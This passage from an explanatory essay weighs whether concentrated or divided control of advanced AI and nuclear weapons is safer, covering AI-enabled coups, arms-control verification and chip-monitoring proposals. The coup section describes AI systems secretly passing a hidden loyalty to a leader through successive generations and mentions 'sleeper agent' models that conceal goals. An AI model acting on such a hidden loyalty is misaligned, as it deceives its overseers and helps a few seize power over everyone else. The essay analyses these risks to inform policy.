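Some people extend this case to superintelligence, arguing that one person or small group in control of an obedient superintelligent system would have less reason to be cruel than past rulers did. Kings and dictators feared rivals who might kill them, needed their subjects' labour, and relied on advisers who were afraid to tell them the truth. In 1959, for example, a Soviet party chief in Ryazan promised Khrushchev that the region would triple its meat production, and met the target partly by slaughtering so many animals that production later collapsed. A ruler with no rivals, an honest AI adviser and machines to do all the work could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing.

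Defenders of concentration also doubt that control spread among many holders would be stable. If millions of people had AI that could design new weapons, a few of them would use it to do so. Stopping them might take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold concentrated power anyway.

The argument about surveillance is hard to answer if one person's AI could cause a global disaster. The argument about character is weaker. Nobody has ever held such secure power, so there is no direct evidence of how it affects people, and those who win a struggle for it are unlikely to be typical. A ruler with nothing to fear would also not need to listen to critics, and could tell the AI adviser to flatter more. Even if the ruler were kind, everyone else would live by the ruler's permission, as slaves do under a kind master.

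To compare the two dangers with invented numbers, suppose that creating a monopoly carries a one-time 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny and no other risk. If rivalry carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year, its total risk passes 5 percent after a little over five years. At 0.2 percent a year, this takes about 26 years. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.2 percent and shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total over all future time is only about 4 percent, so the monopoly is never the safer choice.

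The case for a monopoly therefore relies on the same assumption as the weak conclusion, that rivals cannot keep reducing the risk. It also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Survivors might recover from a limited nuclear war, but a tyranny with loyal machines might last as long as its rulers wanted.

### Coups and uncorrected mistakes

A monopoly would also give people a reason to seize it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, explains how a small group or even one person might do so. At present even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obeyed no one else.

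The leader of an AI company might seize power secretly. The company's AI systems could build a hidden loyalty to that leader into the next generation, which would do the same to the one after, until the army was using AI with this loyalty to run its robots. Executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and have it design weapons, plan a coup or hack military systems. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

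Forethought thinks a coup is possible even if several companies have similar AI, but much more likely if one project is far ahead. Outsiders would then have little chance of finding a hidden loyalty in its AI, and nobody else would have comparable AI to resist with. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising development in one project unless they need to do so to reduce other risks. It also advises them to buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

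This is a forecast about AI far more capable than today's. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but passing a hidden loyalty through several generations of AI and a series of military tests would be much harder. The more general worry about coups does not depend on AI. The plotters who took Gorbachev's nuclear briefcase in 1991 failed within days. If similar plotters took over a world government, no foreign power would be left to oppose them.

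A monopoly can also break apart. When the Soviet Union dissolved, its nuclear warheads were in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and moving them all to Russia took until 1996. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, and the governments cooperated. In a civil war, several factions might each control some of the weapons, which would make premise 1 true again. Each faction would also have a strong reason to strike before the others organised.

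A single authority's mistakes could also be harder to correct. If one of several governments adopts an unsafe AI system, the others may notice the harm and choose differently. A single authority might use the same system everywhere, and nobody outside it would be able to make it stop.

### When is divided power safer?

Many systems survive because no single part is essential. An animal can survive the loss of any one of its cells, and shops still had food during the lockdowns of 2020 because millions of people adjusted without waiting for instructions. Some writers on AI conclude that the world would be more resilient if power were fragmented, because no small group could dominate or destroy it.

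Whether a single centre of control would be safer depends on how many holders have to go wrong before everyone suffers. Suppose each holder has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming malicious or making a terrible mistake. With one holder, the risk is 10 percent. With three, the chance that all go wrong is only 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one does is about 27 percent. Three holders are therefore much safer than one if the good holders can restrain a bad one, as they might restrain a would-be tyrant, but more dangerous if a single bad holder can kill everyone before the others can respond.

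This favours letting many companies and countries have AI that defenders can cope with, but not AI that could help anyone start a pandemic. The same technology may move from the first group to the second as it improves. Nuclear weapons fall between the two, because a holder's rivals can usually deter it from attacking them but cannot undo an attack.

Governments can also divide control without adding holders, or keep several holders and make it safer for them to coexist.

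### Requiring several consents

Joint control weakens premise 1 by requiring each party's consent. It extends the two-person rule from officers to governments, so one government's misjudgement is not enough to launch a weapon.

Britain and the United States shared control of 60 Thor missiles in eastern England from about 1959 to 1963. A British officer and an American officer each had a key, and a nuclear launch required both keys. But the two countries were allies, and the arrangement did not reduce the number of holders, because each country also had other nuclear weapons that it could use alone.

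Rivals would find joint control much harder to accept, because a weapon that needs Moscow's consent to fire cannot deter Moscow. Whichever side physically held the weapon could also try to bypass the other's lock. Joint control therefore makes more sense for things that neither rival needs to threaten the other with, such as a shared stock of nuclear fuel or a shared AI project. Even then, premise 1 would still hold if either side had a secret project of its own.

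### Protecting each side's weapons

Survivable forces make it impossible to disarm a rival, which weakens premise 2 and therefore premise 3. Their great practical advantage is that they require little trust, because a country can hide its submarines whether or not its enemy keeps its promises.

Treaties can help keep these forces effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited Soviet and American missile defences, so that each side could expect any missiles that survived an attack to get through. START II, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, which give an attacker the most to gain from striking first. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the 1972 treaty.

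Such measures weaken the strong conclusion more than the weak one, because they give leaders time to check a warning but leave in place thousands of weapons that an accident or a reckless order could still set off.

### New START

Mutual limits and inspection weaken premise 4. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could have up to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The real number of deployed warheads could exceed 1,550 because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying only one. The treaty did not limit short-range weapons or warheads in storage.

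Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers to protect their design. The two countries exchanged detailed data twice a year and told each other when they moved or converted missiles. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles.

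New START worked for years between governments that distrusted each other, whereas the Baruch Plan never took effect. One reason is that New START left both countries with large, secure arsenals. A country that cheated undetected would have gained a few more warheads but still could not have disarmed its rival, so inspectors did not have to catch every violation.

Most of the transparency that the treaty provided in practice had gone before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sharing the data, though it promised to respect the limits. The expiry removed the legal limits and the right to inspect, which the two governments might otherwise have revived.

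President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. On the day the treaty expired, President Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, modernised treaty. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither country can fully check such a promise. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and both countries have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles.

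### Checking what AI chips do

For AI, inspectors would have to check what the chips are computing as well as how many there are. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a security processor to each powerful AI chip. The processor could let outsiders verify how the chip had been used, or block uses that an agreement prohibited. This would weaken both parts of premise 4, since governments could verify each other's restraint and bind their own chips to the agreement.

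Rivals would first have to trust the security processor, which might contain a hidden weakness known only to its makers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could design it together and justify every choice to one another. If they could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own version, and both would be installed in the same device, which would lock if their outputs ever differed. A weakness in one would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. The blocs would still need a protective casing that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's.

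Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and testing about one device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one, but the chance would be under 10 percent with 100 tampered devices and 0.1 percent with one. That might stop a country from secretly training a large model, which takes thousands of chips. It would be much less useful against the theft of a finished model, for which a single compromised device might be enough.

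### An international limit on AI training

Hardware checks are useful only if there is an agreement for them to enforce. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues for such an agreement. Countries would ban AI training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would make powerful AI cheaper to train. International inspectors would check compliance, and people could keep using existing models.

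Unlike the Baruch Plan, the proposal would not give one authority ownership of the technology. It would weaken premise 4, and it would keep premise 1 false for superintelligence by stopping every country from building it.

The limit would have to tighten as research reduces the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of that reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years at the slower rate, and fewer than 30 after two years at the faster one. Acting early also matters because inspectors cannot prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Barnett therefore wants governments to begin tracking chips now, even if they have not yet decided to restrict AI.

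Enforcement is the hardest part. Governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, much as Stalin resisted foreign inspectors in the 1940s. Barnett replies that Washington and Moscow later accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite their mutual distrust. But inspectors could miss a few warheads without exposing either country to defeat, while one hidden AI project might be decisive.

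Barnett accepts that in extreme cases governments might have to use military force to stop a violator, and expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would also be worried enough to use it. That is plausible if the violator is a small country with one illegal data centre, but an attack on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, which is also the main objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A more believable threat would be for the other side to leave the agreement and resume its own research. That would deter cheating only if the other side expected to discover the violation early enough to catch up.
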